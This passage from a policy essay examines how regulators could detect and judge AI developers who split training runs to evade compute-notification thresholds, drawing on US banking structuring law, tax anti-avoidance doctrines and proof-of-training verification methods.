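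The choice of unrelated models for comparison matters just as much. Suppose an accuser finds a similarity of 0.93 between two models and points out that random pairs score close to zero. If the two models share an architecture and the random pairs don't, part of the similarity may come from the architecture. The score means little until somebody has run the same test on independently trained models with the same architecture, and preferably with similar data and training settings. The accused developer should be able to repeat the test and propose other comparisons.

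If the match survives, the developer may still have acted properly. Many developers publish weights for others to reuse, and a licence may permit the reuse that the test found. The developer may have named the parent model in its documentation but left the parent's compute out of the total because it misread the rule. If the developer insists that it trained the model from scratch, it can support that claim with checkpoints from the first training steps. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a loss of about ln(100,000), or 11.5, while one that inherited useful weights would normally start much lower.

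## How banking and tax law treat splitting and purpose

An authority that knows exactly how much computation went into a model may still have to decide why the developer divided the work. Banking and tax law have long dealt with this problem, because people also split payments and business deals to stay under limits. The American experience is especially useful, since federal tax agents once seized money from hundreds of businesses mainly because their deposits looked suspicious.

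### The $10,000 report and the offence of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Customers could avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, so *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

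A bank only has to add up the transactions it knows about, and it can be hard to determine what a bank knows. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from the Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, deals with a customer who paid cash through two agents of one firm on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the firm knew about both. A developer with accounts at two subsidiaries of one cloud company would raise a similar question about what the company knows.

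The daily total also misses a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), other businesses that receive cash have a broader duty to add up "related transactions". This is closer to a lineage count because it depends on whether the payments belong together.

In 1986, Congress closed the gap for bank customers by making it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements" (U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). An offender can go to prison for up to five years, or up to ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

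Purpose matters so much in banking because the aggregation rule is narrow. The two $9,000 deposits never become reportable, so only the customer's reason for splitting them can make them unlawful. A lineage count would add them together whatever the reason for the split.

### What an offender has to know

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) decided what a person must know to be guilty of structuring, although the ruling stood for only eight months. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. A casino employee took him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that banks had to file reports too, so he bought several cheques, each for less than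 $10,000 and from a different bank.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. At the time, the law punished only people who "willfully" broke the ban on structuring. The ban already applied only to people who intended to evade the report, so the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to require something more. It concluded that the government must prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

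The government had argued that nobody structures cash innocently. The majority gave counterexamples. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Other people might worry that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The four dissenting judges replied that anyone who sets out to evade a report knows that the law regulates cash, and that ignorance of the law is normally no defence.

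The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because agents had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. In September 1994 Congress sided with the dissenters and removed the wilfulness requirement from the offence. *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), given to Congress on behalf of the Justice Department, states that prosecutors must now prove that someone structured transactions, knew about the reporting requirement and intended to evade it.

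The company in the earlier example trained a model in four workloads of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and changed providers so that nobody's records would show the total. If a compute rule followed *Ratzlaf*, the authority would have to prove that the company knew such splitting was illegal, for example by showing that its lawyers had warned it. Under the 1994 amendment, the authority would only have to prove that the company knew about the duty to notify and split the run to avoid it. The *Ratzlaf* standard would rarely protect a frontier developer with a legal department, but it could protect a small firm that misunderstood the rule. Legislators should choose between the two standards from the start, because investigators collect the evidence that the law requires.

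The amended law also distinguishes between having a reason to avoid the report and having another reason to make small deposits. The shopkeeper who avoids the report because she fears an audit now commits a crime, even if she owes no tax. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits because her insurance doesn't cover larger amounts of cash commits no crime, because she isn't trying to avoid the report. Likewise, a developer that hides a run to keep trade secrets from leaking is evading the rule, even though its reason is understandable, but a developer whose leases ran out isn't evading it.

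### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. According to Cronan, agents need a warrant based on probable cause to seize the money, and the government must then show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined how Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators had used this power. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) covers a random sample of 301 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 of them, and in 252 of those (91%) they found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was connected with any other illegal activity. The IRS had identified tax violations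 in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 per case, from people against whom it had established nothing except the alleged structuring.

The investigators had relied mainly on patterns in bank records. Of the 235 files that showed how they justified a seizure, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which suggests those customers weren't always trying to avoid a report. Only six files contained evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure.

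When investigators did talk to the owners, 54 of 229 gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as insurance limits or cash withdrawals to buy stock. The auditors found evidence that the investigators had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those 54 cases.

Lawful money can be structured too, so the audit doesn't show that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. Those admissions may not be conclusive, because TIGTA found that in 202 of the interviews the investigators had not adequately informed the owner about matters such as who they worked for, why they were asking or the seizure itself. The bank records identified many people who really were keeping their deposits small, but were a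 poor guide to their reasons.

The process did little to correct mistakes. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Police forces and other agencies that helped with a case could also claim a share of the money. By September 2015 they had been approved to receive 44% of the $57.5 million forfeited in cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015. An authority that enforces a compute rule shouldn't keep the fines it collects, because quick settlements would then pay for its budget.

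In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015.

Returning the money proved harder than changing the policy. Fort (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort* that the IRS had invited past owners to petition for their money and had received 464 petitions. The IRS could decide 208 itself, and it granted 174 of those, returning about $9.9 million. The other 256 came from cases that had gone through a court, so the Justice Department had to decide them. The IRS recommended relief in 194, but Cronan reported that the department granted only 41 and returned $1.9 million. The department's regulations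 required it to presume that each forfeiture was valid, and in some of the cases it denied, it cited evidence of other crimes or continued structuring.

Congress wrote the restriction on seizures into the forfeiture section of the U.S. Code in 2019. The IRS may seize money for structuring only if the money has an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days, and an owner can then request a court hearing. The offence didn't change, so someone who splits lawful money to avoid a report can still go to prison.

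Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank doesn't have to report a customer as suspicious just because transactions are at or near $10,000. It needs some reason to suspect unlawful activity. Banks must still look for structuring across different days and institutions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*.

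A series of workloads just below a threshold deserves the same treatment. The 2019 law is also a possible model for grading penalties. A developer that hid the size of a run but tested the model thoroughly and kept it secure resembles a business that structured lawful money, and its conduct is less serious than hiding a run to skip the tests.

### Tax law's tests of form and purpose

Tax law starts from the principle that people may arrange their affairs to owe less. In *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an example from its 1873 decision in *United States v. Isham*. A stamp duty of two cents applied to cheques of $20 or more, and a person who owed $20 could lawfully avoid it by writing two cheques for $10, because the duty applied to each cheque separately. If a compute rule likewise applied to each workload, and didn't also ban splitting work to stay under the threshold, a developer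 could lawfully split its run in the same way.

*Gregory v. Helvering*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1935, shows the limit of this freedom. Evelyn Gregory's company owned valuable shares that she wanted to sell for herself. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within days so that the shares passed to her. She then claimed the lower tax that applied to a corporate reorganisation. The Court accepted that she was free to reduce her taxes by lawful means and set her motive aside. It ruled against her because the second company had never done any business, so the transaction was not a reorganisation in the legal sense.

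Suppose the company with four hidden workloads had given each one to a new subsidiary, which trained the weights for six weeks, passed them on and closed. The company could then argue that no subsidiary had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Under the reasoning in *Gregory*, an authority would disregard the subsidiaries and find one model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even without evidence of purpose.

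American courts also use the step transaction doctrine, under which they treat a series of formally separate steps as a single transaction. They have developed three versions of the test, and the four workloads might pass or fail depending on which one the authority applied:

- **Binding commitment:** When the first step began, was the taxpayer already bound to take the later ones? If the company had signed all four leases at the start, the workloads would count as one. If it signed them one at a time, they might not.
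- **Mutual interdependence:** Would each step have been pointless without the others? A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a planned run is usually of little use, so the workloads would probably count as one.
- **End result:** Were the steps parts of a single plan to reach a particular outcome? A training plan for the whole model would show that they were.

The tests in the step transaction doctrine can be less strict than a lineage count when applied to model updates. If customers used each version before the developer trained the next, the updates were not interdependent, and the developer may not have planned them together. The European Commission would still add up their computation if the same developer made them all. A legislator therefore shouldn't replace a lineage rule with the doctrine, although its tests are useful for deciding whether a developer had one plan from the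 beginning.

Under the economic substance doctrine, a transaction's tax treatment depends partly on its purpose. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010 as a two-part test. Apart from any effect on federal income tax, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. A transaction that fails either part doesn't qualify for the tax benefit.

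Suppose the company's three moves cost it $300,000 in lost time, but cheaper chips saved it $500,000. The moves left it $200,000 better off even without any compute rule, so they pass the economic part. They fail the purpose part if nobody at the company considered chip prices until the authority began asking questions. If a manager chose the providers because of those prices, the moves pass both parts. Either way, the company would have to notify the Commission.

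A taxpayer who fails the doctrine's test pays a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return didn't adequately disclose the relevant facts. A compute rule could likewise impose a smaller penalty on a developer that disclosed a doubtful arrangement and turned out to be wrong.

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, introduced in 2013, gives taxpayers more protection from an official's opinion. Arrangements to save tax are abusive only if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. An official who thinks an arrangement is unreasonable must also show that no reasonable view could support it. Contrived or abnormal steps count against the taxpayer, while an established practice that the tax authority had accepted counts in their favour.

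The company that moved when its leases ran out would pass this test easily. The hidden run would be hard to defend, because the duty to notify exists so that the Commission learns about such models, and the company had arranged its moves to prevent that. The test would be most useful for arrangements that fall outside the wording of a rule. For example, a developer might openly combine ten specialised models as the experts in a larger one, knowing that only the largest would count. If competent engineers could defend the design on its merits, the authority should leave the developer alone and ask the legislator to amend the rule.

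### Staying under a limit and disguising a crossing

Training a smaller model to stay under a threshold is compliance. If a developer cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid notifying anyone, it has obeyed the rule, even if its managers put that reason in writing. No model above the threshold exists, and the developer has given up a quarter of its planned training. By contrast, a customer who splits $18,000 into two deposits gives up nothing, because the full $18,000 is still in the bank.

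A carelessly written ban on structuring could make it illegal to train a smaller model to stay under the threshold. Seferis and Fist's definition covers developers who "modify" their workloads to avoid regulation, which, read literally, includes making a run smaller. A law should therefore treat conduct as structuring only if the computation, correctly added up, exceeds the threshold and the developer hid this or tried to.

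| What the developer does | Computation in the model (FLOP) | Result at a threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---:|---|
| Trains a smaller model to avoid the duty to notify | 9 × 10^24 | Compliance |
| Finds a more efficient method and needs less training | 9 × 10^24 | Compliance |
| Splits the run, for any reason, and notifies on time | 1.2 × 10^25 | Compliance |
| Splits the run because of leases and forgets to notify | 1.2 × 10^25 | Breach without structuring |
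| Splits the run to hide the total and doesn't notify | 1.2 × 10^25 | Breach and structuring |

An internal message such as "keep this under 10^25" fits both the first and last rows. The authority can't interpret it without knowing how much computation the developer later used. In Europe, the Commission may still designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, but the developer has done nothing wrong by staying below it.

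### Where the comparison with money and tax fails

In American banking, the customer splits the money but the bank has to file the report. Because the customer has no duty to report, Congress needed a separate offence to cover people like Ratzlaf who evade the report. Under the AI Act, the developer that splits a run is also the provider that has to notify the Commission. If it fails to do so, it is already in breach, and proof of structuring would mainly affect the penalty. A separate offence would matter more if a law required cloud companies to report their customers' runs.

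Money is also interchangeable. Ten deposits of $9,500 make $95,000 whichever accounts they go into, so a bank can add them up. Separate computing jobs combine into a larger one only when something, usually weights, passes from one to the next, so the total on a cloud customer's bill is much weaker evidence than the total in a bank account. But a chain of checkpoints links workloads more firmly than anything links two sums of cash.

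Engineering reasons are often easier to check than a shopkeeper's fear of burglars, because a faulty chip or a power shortage should leave technical records. Those records narrow the dispute about purpose but don't always end it.

The comparison with banking law is weakest for treaties. American investigators can subpoena bank records. They can also interview bank employees, as they did in 93 of the 235 seizure files that TIGTA reviewed, and some of those employees remembered customers taking back cash to stay under $10,000. Treaty inspectors have only the access the parties agreed to, and they can't search a ministry for a memo explaining why a laboratory split its work. Even if they had the memo, they might not know whether its author spoke for the government. A treaty should therefore define violations by amounts of computation and missing declarations, which inspectors have some chance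 of verifying, and shouldn't require them to prove what a state intended.

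## Weighing the evidence of purpose

When a rule or a penalty does depend on purpose, an investigator has to infer it from what the developer did, wrote and said. By then the investigator should have good reason to think that the computation, correctly added up, exceeds the threshold and that the developer didn't declare it. The rest of the work can proceed in this order:

1. Ask whether the arrangement makes sense without the threshold.
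2. Request the plans, budgets and contracts from before the developer split the work.
3. Compare the dates and sizes of the workloads with the rule, and the developer's declarations with other records.
4. Interview the people who made the decision.
5. Combine the evidence, counting each source only once.

### What a competent team would have done

In the counterfactual test, the investigator asks whether a competent team would have chosen the same arrangement without the threshold. To answer this, the investigator compares the arrangement's cost, delay and risk with those of the obvious alternative, using the prices and information the team had at the time.

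The company that moved its run between providers to hide the total had four workloads, each of which kept 2,000 H100 chips busy for about 43 days. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour everywhere, and the new chips stand idle for four days after each move while engineers install and test the training software, one move costs 2,000 × 96 × $2.50, or $480,000. Three moves cost $1.44 million and delay the model by 12 days. They also add risk, because each new cluster may have unfamiliar faults. Extending the first lease would have avoided the expense, delay and added risk.

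A price difference could change the answer. The company pays each new provider for about 47 days and gets 43 days of training, so moving saves money only if the new chips are more than 8% cheaper. At a 15% discount, the company would save about $370,000 per move. If the first provider refused to extend the lease, the investigator has to compare the moves with a different alternative, such as waiting for chips.

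If the company can show neither a discount nor a refusal, it spent $1.44 million and 12 days on something the investigator can't see. This is informative because companies seldom do that without a reason, but the reason may have nothing to do with the threshold. The company may have old training software that doesn't work on the larger clusters available on long leases. When chips are scarce, a team may take a short lease because waiting for a long one looks riskier. The company may also want to keep its model's size secret from cloud companies that train competing models.

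Commercial secrecy explains why a developer would hide its total compute from its providers, but it is a weaker explanation for hiding the total from the authority, which the developer could have notified in confidence.

An efficient arrangement doesn't clear a developer either, since an evader will prefer a split that also saves money. Managers may have wanted both to save money and to evade the rules, and the legal tests of purpose described earlier differ in how they treat such cases.

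An investigator who already suspects evasion may see any unusual arrangement as contrived. To guard against this, the investigator can ask several independent engineers how they would run the job, telling them its size and the chips and prices available at the time, but not the threshold or what the developer did. If two out of five propose changing providers, as the developer did, that choice was probably within the normal range. The investigator can also check the developer's smaller runs. If it moved models trained with 10^23 FLOP between providers just as often, the threshold is unlikely to be the reason for the moves.

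### Plans and budgets

Plans from before the split are usually the best evidence of purpose, because the people who wrote them were trying to train a model, not persuade an investigator. A large developer should have plenty of them. Erben and colleagues say that by the time a developer commits chips to pre-training, it knows how many chips each phase will use, how efficiently they should run, how often they are likely to fail, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The AI Act allows the Commission to request such information. The four workloads would cost about $21 million in chip rental, and a company that claimed to have spent that much without a written plan would have to explain why. A start-up might have decided on the split in a conversation and have only a few messages to show.

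The investigator should find out when the plan changed from one continuous run to four workloads. If it changed just after the provider announced that it wouldn't renew the lease, the timing supports the company. If it changed after a discussion of what each provider would be able to see, the timing is strong evidence against the company. Legal advice about the threshold is much more ambiguous, because careful companies also consult lawyers about rules they intend to follow.

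A budget that lists all four workloads as one project shows that the company knew they formed a single run. It undermines a claim that nobody thought to add them up, but it doesn't show why the company divided them. Companies can alter or backdate their own documents, so copies held by others, such as a quotation in a provider's email archive, are more reliable.

### Timing and totals near a limit

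A developer that was already changing providers before anyone proposed a compute threshold can't have started because of it. If a developer starts soon after the threshold takes effect, the timing is only weak evidence of evasion, because a change in leases or chip prices could also explain the switch.

The investigator can check which runs the company moved. Cheaper chips would be a reason to move small runs as well as large ones. They are a less convincing explanation if the company kept its small runs with one provider and began moving only those expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A shortage of large clusters could produce the same pattern, so the company's requests for chips are also relevant evidence.

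Totals that look incriminating because they fall just below a limit are easier to interpret for a whole population than for one company. Suppose an authority finds 30 models with declared totals between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, when it would expect about 12 based on the counts just outside that range. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 such counts. The limit has probably affected about 18 of the models, but the authority can't tell which ones. A model picked at random from the cluster has a 60% chance of having been affected.

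Even those 18 developers may have done nothing wrong. Some may have complied by training a smaller model to stay under the limit, and others may have chosen the lower of two defensible estimates. The cluster therefore shows how developers respond to the rule as a group, but does not prove anything about any one of them. A legislator could use it to decide whether to change the rule, and an authority could use it to decide where to check more totals.

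How a single developer responds to a change in the limit can be more revealing than a total close to it. Suppose a developer's workloads usually end at about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a reporting limit of 10^24. As described earlier, monthly leases on 950 chips could produce this by accident. If the authority then doubles the limit and the developer's workloads grow to 1.95 × 10^24, the monthly leases no longer explain both sizes. The developer would need another reason for the larger workloads, such as having rented a larger cluster.

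### False declarations and hidden links

Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based compute estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, although they accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. An authority could make a third estimate from the energy used in training.

This leaves a wide range in which the comparison is largely inconclusive. If the company with four workloads declared only the last one, it would report 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true total. Even an authority with the hardware figures for all four workloads would find a difference well below a factor of ten. Authorities should therefore ask for the figures behind both estimates whenever they differ by more than a factor of two.

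A wrong figure may be a typing error or a misunderstanding. It becomes evidence of purpose if the person who approved it had seen the correct figure, and stronger evidence if the company repeats it after being asked about it specifically. A missing declaration is more ambiguous, because the company may have misread the rule. That explanation is less believable if the company correctly notified the authority about an earlier model.

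Links between accounts raise a similar problem. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could record a customer's corporate structure and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. An authority could then discover that two apparently separate customers have the same owner. But companies set up subsidiaries for tax reasons, and a research team may open its own account because the central one is slow to approve purchases. If nobody asked the company about other accounts, its silence is weak evidence of concealment. If the company answered no on a form that asked whether it controlled other accounts, it made a false statement, and the investigator can find out who completed the form and what they knew.

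### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews should start before the authority commits to a theory, and the investigator should check any explanation that a record could confirm. The American tax agents described earlier often did neither. The engineers who moved the checkpoints may know how the company split the run without knowing why, so the investigator also needs to speak to whoever approved the leases. It helps to interview them separately and to ask open questions before showing them the records.

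A whistleblower can direct an authority to a document or an account that it would never have found on its own. Erben and colleagues recommend anonymous, secure channels for employees of both developers and cloud companies. They note that the AI Act already applies the EU directive on whistleblower protection, and that the authority could consider whether that protection is enough.

A whistleblower may still be mistaken or have seen only part of the decision. Details the authority can check, such as the date of a transfer or the name of an account, make the report more credible. Two employees who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source.

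### Proof of what was trained

The company may deny that the workloads belong together, for example by claiming that the fourth trained a separate model from scratch. The lineage tests described earlier compare finished models, but an investigator can also check the training by repeating part of it.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how someone who has two successive checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat those training steps and see whether the result matches the second checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies this to rules on large training runs. Data centres would log snapshots of model weights, and the developer would have to supply a training record that could have produced each snapshot.

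*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes "proof-of-training-data", in which the developer gives the investigator a transcript containing the training data in the order used, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. The investigator picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second.

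The match isn't always exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, therefore measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting checkpoint, w′ the recorded end, ŵ the recomputed end, and ‖ ‖ the distance between two sets of weights. If recomputation moves the weights by 10 units and ends 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.01. If the developer did no training and submitted the starting checkpoint as the end, the error is 1.

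The investigator doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a share s of the segments is fake and the investigator checks k segments at random, the chance of missing every fake one is at most

(1 − s)^k

If 10% of the segments are fake, an investigator who checks ten segments will miss all the fakes up to 35% of the time. Checking 29 reduces that to less than 5%. The developer must commit to the whole transcript before learning which segments the investigator will check.

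Nguyen and colleagues tested ten checks on small models. Depending on the type of model, between 31% and 49% of runs in which 10% of the training was fabricated passed the checks. Their full method, which also examines training statistics, wrongly rejected no honest runs for two types of model and 4.4% for the third. The largest model had about 500,000 parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 800,000 times as many.

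For a compute rule, the main worry is training that the developer leaves out. The company might join a short, genuine run to the weights from its fourth workload and present the two as one small run. Choi and colleagues simulated such a join with two runs of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. The weights jumped abnormally at the join. The model's memory of its training data also revealed the join. A language model predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar new text, and this advantage normally fades gradually. After the join, the model had no such advantage on the data it had supposedly just seen.

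The company could avoid the jump by presenting its hidden weights as the random starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the developer calculate the random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't freely choose either. These checks add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting any segments the investigator repeats.

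Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates data during training. It can also miss small amounts of undeclared data, which matters less for enforcing a compute threshold than for detecting something like a hidden fault planted in the model. The developer has to reveal its data and weights to the investigator, who needs hardware that can repeat the training steps.

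*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed the verification of training data and compute workloads as unsolved. By 2026, several groups had developed such verification further. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeats sampled parts of fine-tuning on different chips and compares the gradients. The method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results with settings fixed, and at most 1.1% when the researchers reused the same tolerance for other data and settings. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. The method is designed for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, and it detects only deviations that visibly change the gradients.

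*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses confidentiality by proposing to repeat individual blocks of the computation inside a secure environment. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose zero-knowledge proofs, which allow a developer to prove a claim about its training without revealing the model. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so an authority couldn't use it for some of the hardest cases.

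To link two workloads, the investigator can check whether the last checkpoint in one account has the same hash as the first checkpoint in the other. If the company converted the file in between, the hashes will differ, and the investigator has to compare the weights. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar check, which tests whether every segment begins where the previous one ended, but they haven't built it.

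A successful check can establish that the four workloads form one run, but not why the run was split. The company whose leases expired and the company hiding its total compute could submit equally valid transcripts.

A failed check doesn't establish motive either. It could mean that someone cheated, a random error changed a bit, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments give reason for caution about both failed and passed checks. For one type of model, the chips didn't reproduce the same calculation exactly, so the researchers had to accept errors as large as 0.84 in some tests. One partly fabricated segment passed because of such a loose tolerance.

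### Combining the evidence

An investigator can combine several pieces of evidence using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the developer was structuring than if it was not. The investigator starts with the odds of structuring before the new evidence and multiplies them by each ratio in turn.

Suppose 2% of flagged developers are structuring, close to the share in the least favourable screening example earlier. The odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The investigator then finds three things:

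- An early plan proposes keeping each provider's record below 10^25 FLOP (ratio 20).
- The company denied a link between two of its accounts (ratio 5).
- The moves cost $1.44 million and brought no visible benefit (ratio 4).

If the three are independent, the odds become

(1/49) × 20 × 5 × 4 = 400/49 ≈ 8.2

and the probability is 8.2/9.2, or about 89%.

Now suppose all three pieces of evidence come from one former employee, who supplied a copy of the plan, described the denial and estimated the costs. If the employee invented the story, all three are worthless. The investigator should therefore estimate how many times as likely such a witness would be to come forward with this story if it were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 20, the odds are 20/49 and the probability is only 29%. The investigator can raise the probability again by confirming parts of the story independently, for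 example by finding the denial in the provider's files.

Failure logs can also greatly reduce the probability that a company was structuring. Suppose the old providers' maintenance records confirm that a long outage forced each of the three moves, and that such records would be 20 times less likely if the company was structuring. This evidence has a ratio of 1/20 and reduces the probability from 89% to 29%. An ordinary failure log has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the probability, because stops are so frequent that an evader would also have one near every move.

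| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of structuring |
|---|---:|---:|
| The flag alone | 1 | 2% |
| The early plan | 20 | 29% |
| The plan and the denied link | 100 | 67% |
| All three, independent | 400 | 89% |
| All three from one witness | 20 | 29% |
| All three, independent, and outages that forced the moves | 20 | 29% |
| All three from one witness, and outages that forced the moves | 1 | 2% |

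The ratios are illustrative, and an authority with few past cases would have to estimate them. Halving each of the three independent ratios would lower the probability from 89% to about 51%. Two investigators could assign the ratios separately and discuss any large differences before they see the result.

The investigator must also avoid counting the flag twice. The 2% already accounts for the company having several workloads that looked like one run, so that pattern can't count again as new evidence.

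An unsuccessful search should count too. Suppose half of all structuring companies would leave some discussion of the structuring in their emails, and a thorough search finds none. An honest company would almost always produce that result, so the ratio is about 1/2. In the case with three independent pieces of evidence, this would reduce the probability from 89% to 80%. A search of only one manager's mailbox would have a ratio much closer to 1.

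### Who can obtain the evidence

| Evidence | Domestic regulator | Cloud provider | Treaty inspector | Secure chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, budgets and internal messages | Can demand them, within its legal powers | Has only its own correspondence with the customer | Only if the treaty grants access | None |
| Prices, leases and outages | Can request them from both sides | Has its own records | Usually needs the state's cooperation | None |
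| Dates and sizes of workloads | Can combine several companies' records | Sees only its own customers | Sees what the treaty requires | Could record its own work |
| Links between accounts | Can compare owners and payments | Sees links among its own customers | Difficult across companies and borders | Could record checkpoint hashes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Can question people and protect sources | Can question its own staff | Depends on the treaty and the host state | None |
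| Repeated training steps | Needs the transcript and suitable hardware | Normally lacks the code and data | Needs a secure facility both sides accept | Could sign the records used in the check |

A domestic regulator has the best chance of proving purpose, but it may lack the power to obtain records held abroad. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would often need help from other governments to get providers' records. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data that shows compliance. This would help honest developers clear themselves, but an evader would have little reason to take part.

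Treaty inspectors are in a much weaker position. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Cankaya proposes a system in which the inspectors receive signed hashes while the other side keeps the underlying records. The inspectors can then choose random samples to be examined in a secure facility, which releases only what both sides have agreed on. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar arrangement, in which an auditor reports only that a calculation complied with the treaty and that repeating it gave the same result.

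Inspectors would need internal documents to learn about purpose, and a government has good reason to withhold them. Uppsala University (2026) found that 95% of bilateral treaties in its data relied on inspectors from the parties themselves. Under a treaty between two rivals, an inspector asking to read a laboratory's emails would therefore probably work for the other government. War on the Rocks notes that more assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limits on disclosure leave some uncertainty.

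A treaty can specify what happens when inspectors remain uncertain. Under Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, operators would have to switch off AI hardware if the inspection agency could not get enough assurance that it wasn't being used for prohibited activities. The agency wouldn't have to prove intent, but an honest operator could lose the use of its chips because the available inspection tools were inadequate.

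## Declaring, clarifying and deciding a flagged case

An authority that is unsure about a case can usually avoid both switching off the operator's chips and dropping the case if the rule states in advance who must explain what, to whom and by when. Under such a rule, the developer declares linked workloads before they start and can rely on safe harbours for common practices. If a screen still flags the work, the authority privately asks for an explanation, runs a limited technical check if it needs one, and decides. The consequence depends on the finding, and the developer can appeal. Legislators would have to set the deadlines and amounts, so the figures in the examples are only illustrative.

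### Duties that don't depend on purpose

Developers should have to add up the computation in a model, declare it, and correct the figure if it turns out to be wrong, regardless of their intent. An authority can establish a breach of any of these duties from records, and needs evidence of intent only to penalize a developer for deliberate evasion.

If every correction led to a fine, a developer that found a mistake in an old estimate would have a reason to keep quiet, despite its duty to correct it. A developer that corrects its figure within two weeks of finding the error should therefore pay no fine. This exemption should end once the authority asks about the run, because otherwise evaders would declare a low figure and correct it only when caught.

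### Declaring linked workloads in advance

The developer should file a declaration when it reserves chips for a run whose planned total computation exceeds a tenth of the threshold. In Europe, a tenth of the threshold is 10^24 FLOP. The declaration gives the run an identifier and lists the providers and sites, a low and a high estimate of the total, any earlier checkpoint the run starts from, and the person responsible for adding up the computation. If the plan changes, the developer updates the same declaration.

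The declaration's date protects an honest developer by showing that the developer revealed the links before anyone asked. Cloud providers need only the run's identity, so the developer can keep the total from those that train competing models. The law should let the authority use the declaration only to apply the compute rule. If a developer tried to hide one important link by declaring that all its jobs belong together, every false link would raise its declared total.

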